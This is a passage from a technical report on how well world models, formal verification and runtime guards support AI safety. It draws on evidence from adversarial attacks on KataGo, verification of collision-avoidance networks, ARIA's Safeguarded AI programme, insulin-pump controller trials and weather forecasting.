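Go offers a test of whether more accurate world models would remove these failures, because a Go program can have a perfect world model. KataGo, one of the strongest programs, uses the exact rules, so it always predicts the correct board after a sequence of moves. It cannot search to the end of most games, so it relies on a deep network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning. In ordinary games, it plays far better than any human.

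*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attacking program that researchers trained to defeat the Go program KataGo. The attacker steers games towards unusual positions in which stones form a ring, which KataGo misjudges. KataGo's developers added such positions to its training, and the updated networks gradually became immune to the original attacker. The researchers then trained the attacker further, using the equivalent of about three years on one graphics processor. It won 47 per cent of 400 games against a defended network that searched 4,096 positions per move. When KataGo searched 100,000 positions, the attacker won 7 of 40 games (17.5 per cent), though with so few games the true rate could be between about 9 and 32 per cent. Searching more positions probably helped, but it did not remove the weakness.

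*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports attacks on later networks that had received more than twice as much of this defensive training. One new attacker beat the December 2023 network in 91 per cent of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move. It used a different trick, repeatedly getting KataGo to give away two stones. This attack was less effective than the ring attack when KataGo searched more deeply. A stronger network from May 2024 also lost to new attackers, and a human expert could reproduce the attacks.

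Defensive training has therefore stopped particular attacks and made new ones take more computation to find, but it has not made KataGo secure. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* suggests that much more of this training might make successful attacks computationally infeasible to find.

KataGo predicts the position after each move exactly, so the fault must lie in how it searches and evaluates positions. A car with a perfect model of motion would still have to judge which of the predicted situations are dangerous. Engineers can write some of those judgements as formulas, such as one based on the distance to an obstacle, and avoid relying on a network for them. Nobody has written a comparable formula for a good position in Go. The results also depend on an opponent who searches for weaknesses, so they are directly relevant to weapons and to systems that criminals might attack. For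 an insulin pump, they show that a very capable system can have hidden weaknesses, but not how often a patient would encounter one.

### Comparisons with systems that have no world model

Of these studies, only *stable-worldmodel* includes a matched comparison with a trained system that has no world model. That system learned by imitation, from the same demonstrations as the world models, to predict the action an expert would choose given the current image and the goal. The table gives success rates in per cent under unchanged conditions.

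| System | Push-T | Robot arm and cube |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, no world model | 75 | 84 |
| LeWM | 94 | 72 |
| PLDM | 78 | 62 |
| DINO-WM | 92 | 86 |

All three world models beat imitation on Push-T, two of them by a wide margin. On the robot-arm task, imitation beat two of the world models and came within 2 points of the third. A buyer choosing between the approaches would have to test both on the intended task.

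Maes and colleagues did not include the imitation system in their tests with new colours, sizes and shapes, where it might have failed just as badly or held up better. Nazirjonov and colleagues' only baseline without a world model was random actions, and the other 2026 experiments compared world models, or ways of using them, with one another. The evidence therefore shows that learned world models are fragile when conditions change, but not whether they are more or less fragile than the networks they would replace.

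### From simulation to operation

All of these experiments except those on Go took place in simulation. Maes and colleagues explain that researchers rely on simulators because moving a model and its controller to real equipment is slow, expensive and technically difficult. Companies also use world models to test driverless cars, which is a different task from choosing a car's actions.

In their October 2026 survey of 163 works, Wang and colleagues separate four levels of evidence: whether predictions are accurate, whether they lead to good plans, whether the resulting behaviour is safe, and whether the system stays safe through long operation, faults and software updates. They find little evidence at the fourth level. Most of the relevant studies test a single alarm, backup controller or software release, and hardly any follow a system through repeated updates. The survey does not count how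 many studies used simulation.

Tests with real data or equipment often do not establish that a system operates safely. OccWorld, a driving model, predicts which parts of a scene other objects will occupy. Its developers compared its planned paths with recorded drives but did not let it control a car. In DayDreamer, physical robots learned tasks with the help of a world model. This demonstrates ability on real hardware, but task success does not measure injuries or near misses.

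One of the few direct tests of monitoring used a real quadcopter. Researchers detected unexpected forces on it by comparing its world model's predictions with its actual motion. As the survey points out, detecting a problem does not show that the aircraft could recover in time. To show that, engineers would have to test the alarm together with the controller that takes over, including the delay between them.

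## Formal guarantees and what they assume

Engineers can sometimes prove in advance that a backup controller will always act in time. Supporters of world models consider such proofs a major reason to switch, since nobody can prove how a system will affect its surroundings without a model of those surroundings. However, a guarantee doesn't always require replacing deep learning, because engineers can also prove some properties of deep networks and can put an unverified network inside a system that has a proof.

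### What a proof covers

A formal guarantee is a mathematical proof that a system S meets a written specification φ in every environment that a model E allows:

S ∥ e ⊨ φ for every e in E.

The symbol ∥ means that the system and the environment run together, and ⊨ means that every resulting behavior satisfies φ. Unlike testing, which covers only the cases that someone ran, a proof covers every case in E, even if there are infinitely many.

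In an invented example, the specification φ for a car's emergency brake is that the car never hits an obstacle. The assumptions in the model E are that the obstacle stands still, that the sensors measure the gap exactly, and that full braking reduces the car's speed by 8 metres per second every second. At a speed of v metres per second, the stopping distance is then v²/16 metres. Ten times a second, the brake checks the driver's current command. If following it for another tenth of a second would leave a gap shorter than the stopping distance at the new speed, the brake overrides the driver and stops the car.

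At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the stopping distance is 25 metres. If the gap is 26 metres and the driver holds that speed, the gap will be 24 metres a tenth of a second later, which is too short to stop in. The brake therefore acts at once, and the car stops with a metre to spare. In general, full braking shortens the gap and the stopping distance by the same amount, so it never uses up spare distance, and the brake blocks any command that would use more than the spare distance available. This proves that a car that starts with enough room to stop will always have enough.

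On a wet road, the same car might decelerate at only 5 m/s². It would then need 40 metres to stop, and if the brake acted 26 metres from the obstacle, the car would hit it at about 43 km/h. The proof is correct but doesn't apply, because E does not include wet roads. Engineers could widen E to include ice by assuming a deceleration of only 1 m/s². The brake would then stop a car travelling at 72 km/h whenever anything stood within 200 metres, which would make it useless in a city.

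*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives a simple formula for how errors in the model E weaken a guarantee. If E is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a system proven safe for n steps will actually be safe with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The emergency brake makes 36,000 checks an hour. If E is wrong once in a million checks, the proof guarantees only a 96.5 per cent chance that an hour's driving will be safe. To support aviation's target of one failure in a billion hours, E could be wrong no more than once in 36 trillion checks, and engineers would need evidence for that figure.

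### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues use the term "guaranteed safe AI" for systems that combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier to produce a quantitative guarantee. For each component, they rank possible versions by how much safety each would provide if it worked.

| Component | Purpose | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (E) | Predicts the effects of the system's actions | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect (level 1 of 5) | A model with a proof that it agrees with the laws of physics (level 4 of 5) |
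| Safety specification (φ) | Defines which effects are acceptable | The intuitions of human judges (level 1 of 7) | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety properties (level 6 of 7) |
| Verifier | Establishes how reliably the system meets φ | Ad hoc tests (level 1 of 10) | A proved upper limit on the probability of failure (level 9 of 10) |

Causal models that experts have fully checked are at level 3 of the first scale, two levels above an opaque learned simulator. The framework is therefore a reason to use causal and engineered models to check a system's actions, but not necessarily to choose them.

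For a self-driving car, φ would be a ranked set of driving rules, and E would describe the car's parts, the weather and other road users. A monitor would check during each journey whether E's assumptions still held. If they failed, a backup system would take over and follow a smaller set of core rules.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in advanced AI. They point out that users got around ChatGPT's safety measures within a day of its release, despite months of prior evaluation. They also note that about a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, whereas fewer than 0.4 per cent now fail per decade, and they credit the improvement to better theory. The comparison supports their approach most strongly where physics describes an AI system's surroundings as well as it describes a bridge.

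Yoshua Bengio, one of the framework's authors, has also proposed "Scientist AI", a system that would form theories about the world without acting in it. Worden describes its two main parts as a world model, which assigns probabilities to competing theories, and an inference machine, which uses them to answer questions. It could estimate the risk of another AI's proposed action a as

P(harm | a) = Σ P(T | data) × P(harm | a, T),

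where the sum runs over the theories T. Suppose it gives a 90 per cent probability to a dry road, where a manoeuvre has a 0.01 per cent chance of causing a crash, and 10 per cent to an icy road, where the chance is 5 per cent. The overall risk is about 0.5 per cent. A guard with a limit of 0.1 per cent would block the manoeuvre, while one that considered only the most probable theory would allow it. This method reduces the danger of relying on a single wrong model, but it cannot account for a theory that nobody has included.

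Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to develop Scientist AI. In January 2026, Worden still described Scientist AI as a proposal, and objected that Bengio's short-term plans use neural networks for both of its parts. Its risk estimates would then depend on deep learning.

### How to prove something about a network

A deep network with fixed weights is a mathematical function, so engineers can try to prove facts about its output. Many networks use neurons called ReLUs, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Consider a network with two of them:

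h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, −x), y = h₁ + h₂.

Let x be a car's distance from the centre of its lane, from −1 metre on the left to 1 metre on the right, and let y be the strength of the steering correction. The specification is that y never exceeds 1.5.

A verifier first calculates bounds for each neuron. Both h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2. This bound is too loose to prove the specification because it doesn't account for the two neurons never being positive at the same time. The verifier then splits the problem into two cases. If x is 0 or more, h₂ is 0 and y equals x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, h₁ is 0 and y equals −x, which is also at most 1. The specification therefore holds for every position in the lane. If it had required y to stay below 0.8, the first case would have produced a counterexample, such as x = 0.9.

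Each extra ReLU can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 of them could have about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method that avoids most of the splitting into cases. It searches for an input that would break the specification, temporarily allowing neurons to have impossible values. It then repairs these values one at a time, and splits a neuron into two cases only after repairing it repeatedly. If every case ends in a contradiction, no input breaks the specification. In practice, splitting about a tenth of the neurons was often enough to determine the state of all the others.

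### The collision-avoidance networks

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on whether to turn to avoid another aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs and took five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. The networks were the proposed replacement for a table of advice that took up more than 2 gigabytes. Engineers worried that certified aircraft computers lacked the memory for the table, so they trained the networks to reproduce it in under 3 megabytes.

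| Specification | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit (lower scores are better) | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated advice | 36 | Proved for 1, broken by 35 |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 | Proved for all |
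| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Broken |

The last result exposed a real fault, an input on which the network disagreed with the table, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The 35 failures in the second row came from a poor specification. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice even when the intruder is far away, and the researchers later judged this acceptable. A verifier can find a mismatch between a network and a specification, but people have to decide which one to correct.

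These proofs cover only the network's advice for given sensor readings, so they don't show that the aircraft will avoid a collision. To prove that following the advice prevents collisions, engineers would need a model of how both aircraft move and how accurate the sensors are. Katz and colleagues suggested combining their method with earlier work on such models. They also noted that their program used rounded arithmetic, so its proofs were not completely rigorous.

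### What verifiers can handle now

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports on an annual competition for programs that verify neural networks. The main track had 3,373 problems, with an average time limit of 141 seconds. The networks ranged from about a hundred weights to 138 million. The best program, α,β-CROWN, settled 94 per cent of the problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Researchers proposed the problems and the competing teams voted on which to include, so that percentage does not measure how many practical networks engineers can verify.

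The specifications are usually much narrower than "the car never hits a pedestrian". For image networks, a typical one requires the label of a particular photograph to stay the same when the brightness of its pixels changes slightly. Another set of problems concerns camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre. Nobody can write a formula that describes every image containing a pedestrian, so researchers write specifications for slight variations of images whose correct labels they already know.

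Even these narrow guarantees can be hard to obtain. One network, trained to be easy to verify, correctly labelled 83.5 per cent of a standard set of small photographs. For 66 per cent of the photographs, the verifier α,β-CROWN proved that the label would stay correct if each pixel's brightness changed by up to 2 levels out of 255. The verifier ran out of time on another 6.6 per cent. A network trained to withstand changes of 8 levels correctly labelled 57 per cent of the photographs, and the verifier could prove robustness for 35 per cent.

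Controllers with few inputs allow broader specifications. In one group of problems, the task is to prove that a small flying robot's controller will keep it stable over a range of positions and speeds. To make this manageable, the researchers replaced the robot's equations of motion with a small neural network trained to approximate them. A proof therefore applies to the approximation, and engineers would have to bound its error before applying the result to the real robot.

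Verifiers can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 programs gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. The best program gave one such answer, and another gave 955. The organisers can usually detect a false proof only if another program finds a counterexample, so some errors may have gone unnoticed. In the long term, they want to require verifiers to produce proofs that others can check.

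Engineers can prove useful properties of deep networks, but mainly of small controllers with measurable inputs. The tasks these controllers perform are also the ones for which engineers are most likely to have an equation or a table they could use instead of a network.

### Guards around an unproved network

The invented emergency brake is an example of a runtime guard. Its proof doesn't depend on what issues the commands, so the driver could be a deep network with billions of weights. In general, engineers choose a simple backup controller and prove that it can always keep the system safe when it starts from a certain region of states. The complex controller is unrestricted inside that region, and the backup takes over whenever the next action would take the system outside it.

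For dangers of this kind, guarding a network can provide the same guarantee as replacing it with an engineered planner. Both guarantees depend on the same model of the road, and the guarded system can still use the network's skill for ordinary driving. In the obstacle-course experiments with learned world models, a simple distance rule also prevented most collisions, although it came with no formal proof of safety.

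However, a guard requires a safe alternative, such as stopping, which a car can usually do but an aircraft in flight cannot. A guard is also little help when the harm comes from a failure to act. If a network misses a tumour on an X-ray, a guard could catch the error only by examining the X-ray, which would probably require another network.

The most serious weakness is perception. Suppose the emergency brake gets its distances from a camera network that overestimates the gap by 3 metres. When the brake acts at a reported 26 metres, the true gap is 23 metres, and the car hits the obstacle at about 20 km/h. Engineers can subtract a safety margin from each reported distance, but they need statistical tests to choose the margin, and no margin helps if the network misses the obstacle altogether, because the brake then never acts. An engineered planner using the same camera network would have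 the same problem.

A separate sensor, such as radar, makes the guard less dependent on the camera, although fog or an unusual object may cause both to fail. Researchers have also tried to include the camera in the proof. One set of problems in the verification competition concerns a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. A second network generates those images from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers representing other variations in the scene, so a verifier can examine a range of positions at once. But the proof covers only images that the second network can generate, and a reflection or a new runway marking might not be among them.

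Worden proposes a much broader guard, a world model that can veto any harmful output from a large network. Worden argues that this model must cover people as well as physical objects, because a chatbot's advice does harm through what its user believes and does. The rule for building the model is "If you don't understand it, don't let it happen". Following this rule strictly might block most useful conversations at first, but Worden expects engineers to gradually permit more.

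### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas in Britain is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in 2024 under David Dalrymple and runs until the end of 2027. Its original aim was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper", a system that checks the AI's output against a specification before anyone uses it.

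In November 2025, ARIA cancelled a planned phase that would have paid a team to develop specialised machine-learning systems for this work. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that each leading model of the past year had been more capable than expected, so companies would probably produce most of the necessary abilities anyway. Dalrymple also thought it more likely than not that none of the applicants would have been selected.

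Nora Ammann, now the programme's director, set out the new plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she reports that the £18 million set aside for machine learning went to open-source tools that help people and AI agents write models, specifications and proofs. She also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, so the programme now focuses on making society more resilient. Its first priority is cybersecurity, because AI is making attacks easier and software projects produce results quickly. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a firewall with a proof of correctness, to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

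Ammann presents the programme's main demonstrations as goals. The practical success cited in the plan comes from DARPA, the US military's research agency, which about a decade ago funded software with formal proofs for several vehicles, including a crewed helicopter. The software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers. This is good evidence for proofs about conventional software, whose behaviour engineers can define exactly, but much weaker evidence for proofs about hospitals or roads. Even software proofs depend on a model of the hardware, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their chips.

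The programme plans to move on to energy, transport and medical devices. One design combines a main controller with a monitor and a backup controller, and provides a certificate for all three together.

### Writing models and specifications for the physical world

Critics doubt that anyone can write a useful E and φ for most high-stakes tasks. Worden accepts that physics can support a guard for a robot, but calls a model of human society a "daunting research challenge". Physicists know roughly where their theories apply and can often predict what will happen, but theories of human behaviour have vague limits and seldom predict what individuals will do.

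For a medical diagnosis system, one of the framework's examples, Dalrymple and colleagues propose a specification that requires precise diagnoses and effective treatment, and a world model that describes the human body and its environment. The specification restates the goal without defining it, and nobody has a complete model of the body. "Harm" is also hard to define, because people disagree about borderline cases. Engineers can use a measurable substitute, but a powerful system may find actions that satisfy the substitute and still hurt people.

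Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that it can allow for a wide range of human behavior without predicting what people will choose. This works only if the range is narrow enough to leave the system something useful to do. If E allowed a pedestrian to jump in front of a car at any moment, no moving car could be proved safe.

They also argue that an AI capable of carrying out complicated dangerous plans would show that accurate world models are possible. That may be true of a future superhuman system, but it does not help an engineer who needs a model of a hospital today. Their most general reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a real advantage. A road test also assumes that future driving will resemble the test, but testers don't have to describe every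 relevant cause of a crash.

The reply that has gained most support since 2024 is that AI can do much of the work. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems could write world models as readable programs, criticise proposed specifications, and find cases where two specifications disagree. People would not have to trust an AI's proof, because a separate program of a few hundred lines can check it. The 2026 verification competition provides some evidence, as second place went to Vibecheck, a program its developers created in two months using Anthropic's Claude. It settled 3,108 of 3,373 problems, and the organisers recorded no incorrect answers.

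Finding a proof is easier to automate than checking a model against the world. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) surveys AI systems that write programs for robots, laboratories and factories, and concludes that such programs are becoming easy to write while trustworthy evidence about what they do remains hard to get. In one analysis of failed robot tasks, about a quarter involved a success condition that was missing from the instructions or a check that contradicted them. AI judges do not yet solve this problem. The best of 13 tested on robot tasks had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing would give 0.5.

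AI may therefore remove much of the work of writing proofs and some of the work of writing models and specifications. It could probably write the emergency brake's model and proof in minutes. But engineers would still have to measure real roads to learn how often a car can't brake as hard as the model assumes.

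## Side-by-side tests in insulin delivery and weather forecasting

People have checked engineered world models against reality for years in insulin delivery and weather forecasting. Automated insulin pumps compare predictions with a patient's glucose every few minutes, and weather services compare forecasts with observations every day. Deep networks have now done both jobs. Because the engineered models came first, the trials tested replacing them with deep networks, which is the reverse of the switch that critics of deep learning recommend.

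### How an insulin pump uses a model of the body

People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lets the body's cells take in glucose. Without enough insulin, glucose stays high and acids can build up in the blood, a dangerous condition called ketoacidosis. Too much insulin makes glucose fall too low (hypoglycaemia), and the person may lose consciousness. In an automated system, a control algorithm uses readings from a glucose sensor to set the dose an insulin pump delivers. Trials usually report time in range, the percentage of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL).

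Many of these algorithms use model-predictive control (MPC). Mosquera-Lopez, Wilson and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation*, describe a typical version. A physiological model forecasts the patient's glucose, and the controller works out the schedule of doses that should bring it to a target. In simplified form, the controller chooses the doses u that minimise

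Σₖ (Ĝ(t+k) − G*)² + λ Σₖ u(t+k)²,

where Ĝ is the predicted glucose, G* is the target, and λ sets how strongly the controller avoids large doses. As in a robot's planning loop, the pump delivers only the first dose before the controller plans again. The gap between predicted and measured glucose also serves to correct the model's picture of the patient. Omnipod 5, a commercial system, forecasts the next 60 minutes every five minutes, according to *Closed-loop therapy*.

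Suppose a patient's glucose is 180 mg/dL, the target is 110, and each unit of insulin eventually lowers glucose by 40. One unit from an earlier dose is still active. A model that includes this insulin predicts that glucose will fall to 140 without another dose, so the controller gives 0.75 units. A rule that used only the current reading would give 1.75 units, and glucose would fall to 70, the threshold for hypoglycaemia.

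The main alternative, proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, makes no forecast. If e is the gap between measured glucose and the target, the dose is

K_p e + K_i ∫e dt + K_d de/dt.

The three terms in a PID controller respond to the size of the gap between measured and target glucose, how long the gap has lasted and how fast it is changing. *Automated closed-loop control of diabetes* gives two reasons why researchers came to prefer model predictive control (MPC). Its forecasts can allow for the delays in sensing glucose and infusing insulin under the skin, and engineers can fit its model to each patient. Some PID controllers also allow for insulin that is still active.

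### A network trained to copy a controller

In a University of Virginia trial, 15 adults with type 1 diabetes used an MPC controller for 18 hours and a neural network for another 18, in random order. They stayed in a hotel and had the same meals and activities in both sessions, according to the trial's registration on MedPath, *Neural-net Artificial Pancreas (NAP)*. The table gives the results from *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review of seven randomised trials by Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026).

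| | MPC controller | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Time in range | 87.25% | 86.08% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 1.79% | 1.88% |
| Average glucose (mg/dL) | 132.3 | 130.0 |
| Computing time per dose (milliseconds) | 8.3 | 1.4 |

The network did so well because its developers had trained it to reproduce the doses given by the MPC controller, which they ran for about 4.5 million simulated days. When both algorithms received identical inputs during the trial, their doses differed by an average of only 0.031 units an hour. Boris Kovatchev, who led the work, said in the Consultant360 interview *Adding AI Technology to Artificial Pancreas Improves Device Efficiency* that the study's premise was that the two algorithms would behave identically.

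The trial therefore shows that a network can store a good controller in a form that needs less computing. The MPC controller solves an optimisation problem for every dose, while the network only multiplies matrices. Since the sensor reports every few minutes, a delay of 8.3 milliseconds does not harm a patient, but the reduced computing could let the algorithm run on a cheap chip inside the pump. The prototype ACAS Xu networks had a similar purpose.

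This network copied doses calculated by a physiological model, so it also copied any mistakes in that model. The result therefore doesn't show that a network can discover how to dose insulin. The University of Virginia's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* (2024) reports hopes that later versions will learn from thousands of users, but Kovatchev told Consultant360 that the network did no such learning in this trial.

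The trial also provided little evidence about safety. It was too small to test formally for non-inferiority. Together, the 15 participants spent 270 hours, or about 11 days, on the network. If a dangerous event never occurs in that time, the 3/n rule supports only the claim that it happens less than about once every four days of use.

A second Virginia system, AIDANET, replaces the MPC algorithm with a much smaller neural network. It needs 11 kilobytes of storage, compared with about 3,500 for the previous version. *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025) reports a pilot trial in which six adults spent a week on AIDANET and a week on their usual care. Time in range was 66.4 per cent with AIDANET and 63.3 per cent with usual care, and time below 70 mg/dL was 1.6 and 0.9 per cent respectively.

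Usual care meant commercial automated pumps, whose users enter each meal into the pump. AIDANET ran without that information on most days. The pilot therefore changed the algorithm, the equipment and the patient's task at once, so it cannot isolate the effect of the network. With six people, chance could also explain both differences.

### Adding a network to a physiological model

Meals are the hardest part of automated insulin delivery, because glucose starts to rise before the controller can detect that the patient has eaten. Mosquera-Lopez and colleagues tested whether a network could help. Thirteen adults completed the trial, eating without telling the system, once with an MPC controller alone and once with the same kind of controller plus a network designed to detect meals and estimate their size.

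The network detected 20 of 24 meals, on average 26 minutes after they began, and raised four false alarms. Over the four hours after a meal, it reduced the share of time that glucose spent above 180 mg/dL by 10.8 percentage points. Time in range rose by 9.1 points, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 22.9. Participants confirmed each suggested dose and often adjusted it, so the trial did not test a fully automatic system. It is still one of the few direct comparisons of an engineered model with and without a deep network, and its results modestly favour adding the network.

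### Accurate forecasts that get insulin backwards

A network that learned dosing from patients' records would have the same problem as one trained on the invented hospital's records. People with diabetes take insulin when they eat, and more for larger meals, so in their records glucose often rises after a dose, even though insulin lowers it.

*The importance of interpreting machine learning models for blood glucose prediction* (Prendin, Pavan and colleagues, 2023) compares two recurrent networks trained on six weeks of data from one patient. One received the raw records, while the other had an added layer that first processed the insulin and carbohydrate data to help the network learn their separate effects. Their 30-minute glucose forecasts were about equally accurate, with typical errors of 21.4 mg/dL for the raw-data network and 21.7 mg/dL for the other.

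However, the raw-data network had wrongly learned that insulin raises glucose. When Prendin's group used it to suggest extra doses after meals, it never suggested any. In simulations of five periods after meals, the other network's suggestions raised time in range from 60.9 to 80.7 per cent. One patient and five meals are too few to estimate how often the error occurs, but enough to show that a test of forecasting accuracy would not detect it.

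In *Forecasting accuracy is not enough*, Ibrahim, Banjar and colleagues (2026) found the same separation in 25 patients from two datasets. Repeating the latest glucose reading predicted glucose one and two hours ahead more accurately than any of their networks did. That rule cannot represent the effect of insulin, so choosing a model by accuracy would have selected one that was useless for dosing. The researchers then built in how long insulin and carbohydrate remain active, and penalised the network in training whenever more insulin raised its glucose prediction. With these changes, its predictions responded to insulin in the right direction. They did not test whether the size or timing of the response was right, and newer networks that forecast several hours directly might be more accurate than the ones they used.

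These studies support causal knowledge more directly than the sixteen prediction tasks did, because a pump has to act on its forecasts. But both addressed the problem by building that knowledge into a deep network, and neither compared the result with an MPC controller. The Virginia network avoided the problem by learning from a simulated controller's doses instead of patients' habits.

### Does the forecast itself help?

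Model predictive control (MPC) and proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control both predate the use of deep networks in insulin pumps, and comparisons between them test whether a controller benefits from a world model. In a 2016 crossover trial, 20 adults spent 27.5 supervised hours on each controller, including a lunch that was not announced to either controller. Glucose was in range 74.4 per cent of the time with MPC and 63.7 per cent with PID, with no significant difference in time below 70 mg/dL.

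*An overview of advancements in closed-loop artificial pancreas system* reports that Garry Steil, whose early work established PID control for insulin, objected that the result does not extend to every PID algorithm. In *Response to Comment on Pinsker et al*, the investigators agree that PID and MPC both have many variants. They explain that they designed the two controllers from the same model and tuned them in the same simulator to make the comparison fair. Two of the investigators were receiving royalties on patents for the MPC algorithm.

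PID had done slightly better in simulation but then did worse in people. In the meal-detection trial, simulations predicted the network's detection rate and speed quite closely. These results suggest that a simulator can accurately predict how one part of a system will perform and still be wrong about which complete system will do better.

MPC has not consistently done better in later comparisons. Rodrigues and colleagues describe a trial of two systems that adjust insulin during exercise, one using MPC and the other a reactive controller related to PID. Over 76 hours, glucose was in range 71.2 per cent of the time with MPC and 75.5 per cent with the reactive controller. Time below range did not differ significantly during the main exercise session. Both systems used the same neural network to suspend insulin when it predicted low glucose.

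In *The CRUMB study*, Lo Presti, Scirè Calabrisotto and colleagues (2026) gave the same breakfasts to 20 adolescents. Half used a commercial PID pump (the MiniMed 780G) and half used a commercial MPC pump (the t:slim X2 with Control-IQ software). Two hours after an unannounced breakfast (one not entered into the pump), glucose had risen by 56 mg/dL with PID and 87 mg/dL with MPC. The researchers randomised the order of announced and unannounced meals but not the choice of pump, and the two pumps used different sensors.

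The same problems affect *Real‐world glycaemic outcomes observed with the use of Medtronic 780G, Tandem Control‐IQ* (Khan, Sivanantham and colleagues, 2026), a study of 213 adults in London. After adjustment for differences among patients, time in range rose by 21.1 percentage points with the 780G, 15.2 with Omnipod 5 and 10.1 with Control-IQ. Khan and colleagues warn that the different sensors prevent any conclusion about which system is best, and report that nobody has compared the commercial systems directly in a randomised trial. A world model may well help a controller, but good tuning can apparently matter as much.

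### The record of automated pumps in use

The evidence that automated pumps help patients is much stronger than the evidence for any particular algorithm. Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2022), in *Effectiveness and safety of a model predictive control (MPC) algorithm*, pooled randomised trials that compared MPC systems with pumps that patients adjusted themselves. MPC increased time in range by 12.6 percentage points and reduced time below range by 1.1 points. In trials that ran day and night, the gain was about three hours a day. The benefit varied widely between trials. The paper's breakdown by algorithm is doubtful because the same Medtronic system is listed as MPC for one trial and as PID for others.

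Results in ordinary use are similar to those in trials. The figures below come from *The role of automated insulin delivery technology in diabetes* and *Closed-loop therapy*.

| System | Controller | Users | Time in range | Time below range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMed 780G | PID | Over 100,000 | 72.3% | 2.0% |
| Control-IQ | MPC | Over 20,000 | 71.5% | 1% |
| Omnipod 5, adults | MPC | 47,740 | 66% | 0.9% |
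| Omnipod 5, ages 2 to 17 | MPC | 22,162 | 61% | 1.2% |

The table can't be used to rank the systems because their users differ. But it does show that tens of thousands of people rely on MPC, an engineered world model, to set their doses of insulin, a potentially lethal drug. No neural network that sets insulin doses has a comparable record.

Rare emergencies are harder to assess. *Real-World Use of Control-IQ Technology* (Graham, Mueller and colleagues, 2024) found that severe hypoglycaemia and ketoacidosis were less common among Control-IQ users than in historical data, but the study had no control group and several of its investigators worked for the manufacturer. *Type 1 Diabetes* (German Center for Diabetes Research, 2025) describes a registry study of 13,922 young people that compared automated pumps with pumps that patients adjusted by hand. Automation was associated with fewer hypoglycaemic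 comas (0.62 against 0.91 per 100 patient-years) but more ketoacidosis (1.74 against 0.96).

Patients in the registry were not randomly assigned, so differences between the groups may explain part of this. Small trials do not resolve the question. *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems and Glucose Management in Children and Adolescents* pooled six trials, with seven cases of ketoacidosis in the automated groups and one in the control groups, and reports a rate ratio of 2.24 with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.13 to 4.42. Eight events are too few for such a narrow interval. Even if they had been split evenly, the interval would run from about a quarter of the estimated ratio to four times that ratio.

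*Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* reports that investigators attributed the cases in its trials to misuse or to failures of the tube that carries insulin into the body, not to the algorithm. An MPC controller's forecast assumes that the insulin dose it sets reaches the body, so a blocked tube makes the forecast wrong even if the controller's model of physiology is good. But hand-adjusted pumps have the same tubes, so blockages alone do not explain the difference in the registry.

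### Physics-based and learned weather forecasts

A physics-based weather forecast starts from an analysis, an estimate of the current state of the whole atmosphere. A computer divides the atmosphere into cells and uses equations for motion, heat and moisture to calculate how each cell will change, a few minutes at a time. It uses approximate formulas for clouds and turbulence smaller than a cell. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which serves national weather services, runs one of the leading models of this kind, with cells about 9 kilometres across.

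ECMWF's learned system, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), contains none of these equations. It is a deep network that takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts the state six hours ahead:

x(t + 6h) = f_θ(x(t), x(t − 6h)).

Feeding each prediction back into the network 40 times produces a ten-day forecast. The formula has no term for an action, because forecasters cannot change the weather. A weather network therefore can't misjudge the effect of a treatment, as the glucose networks did. Its users want an accurate forecast.

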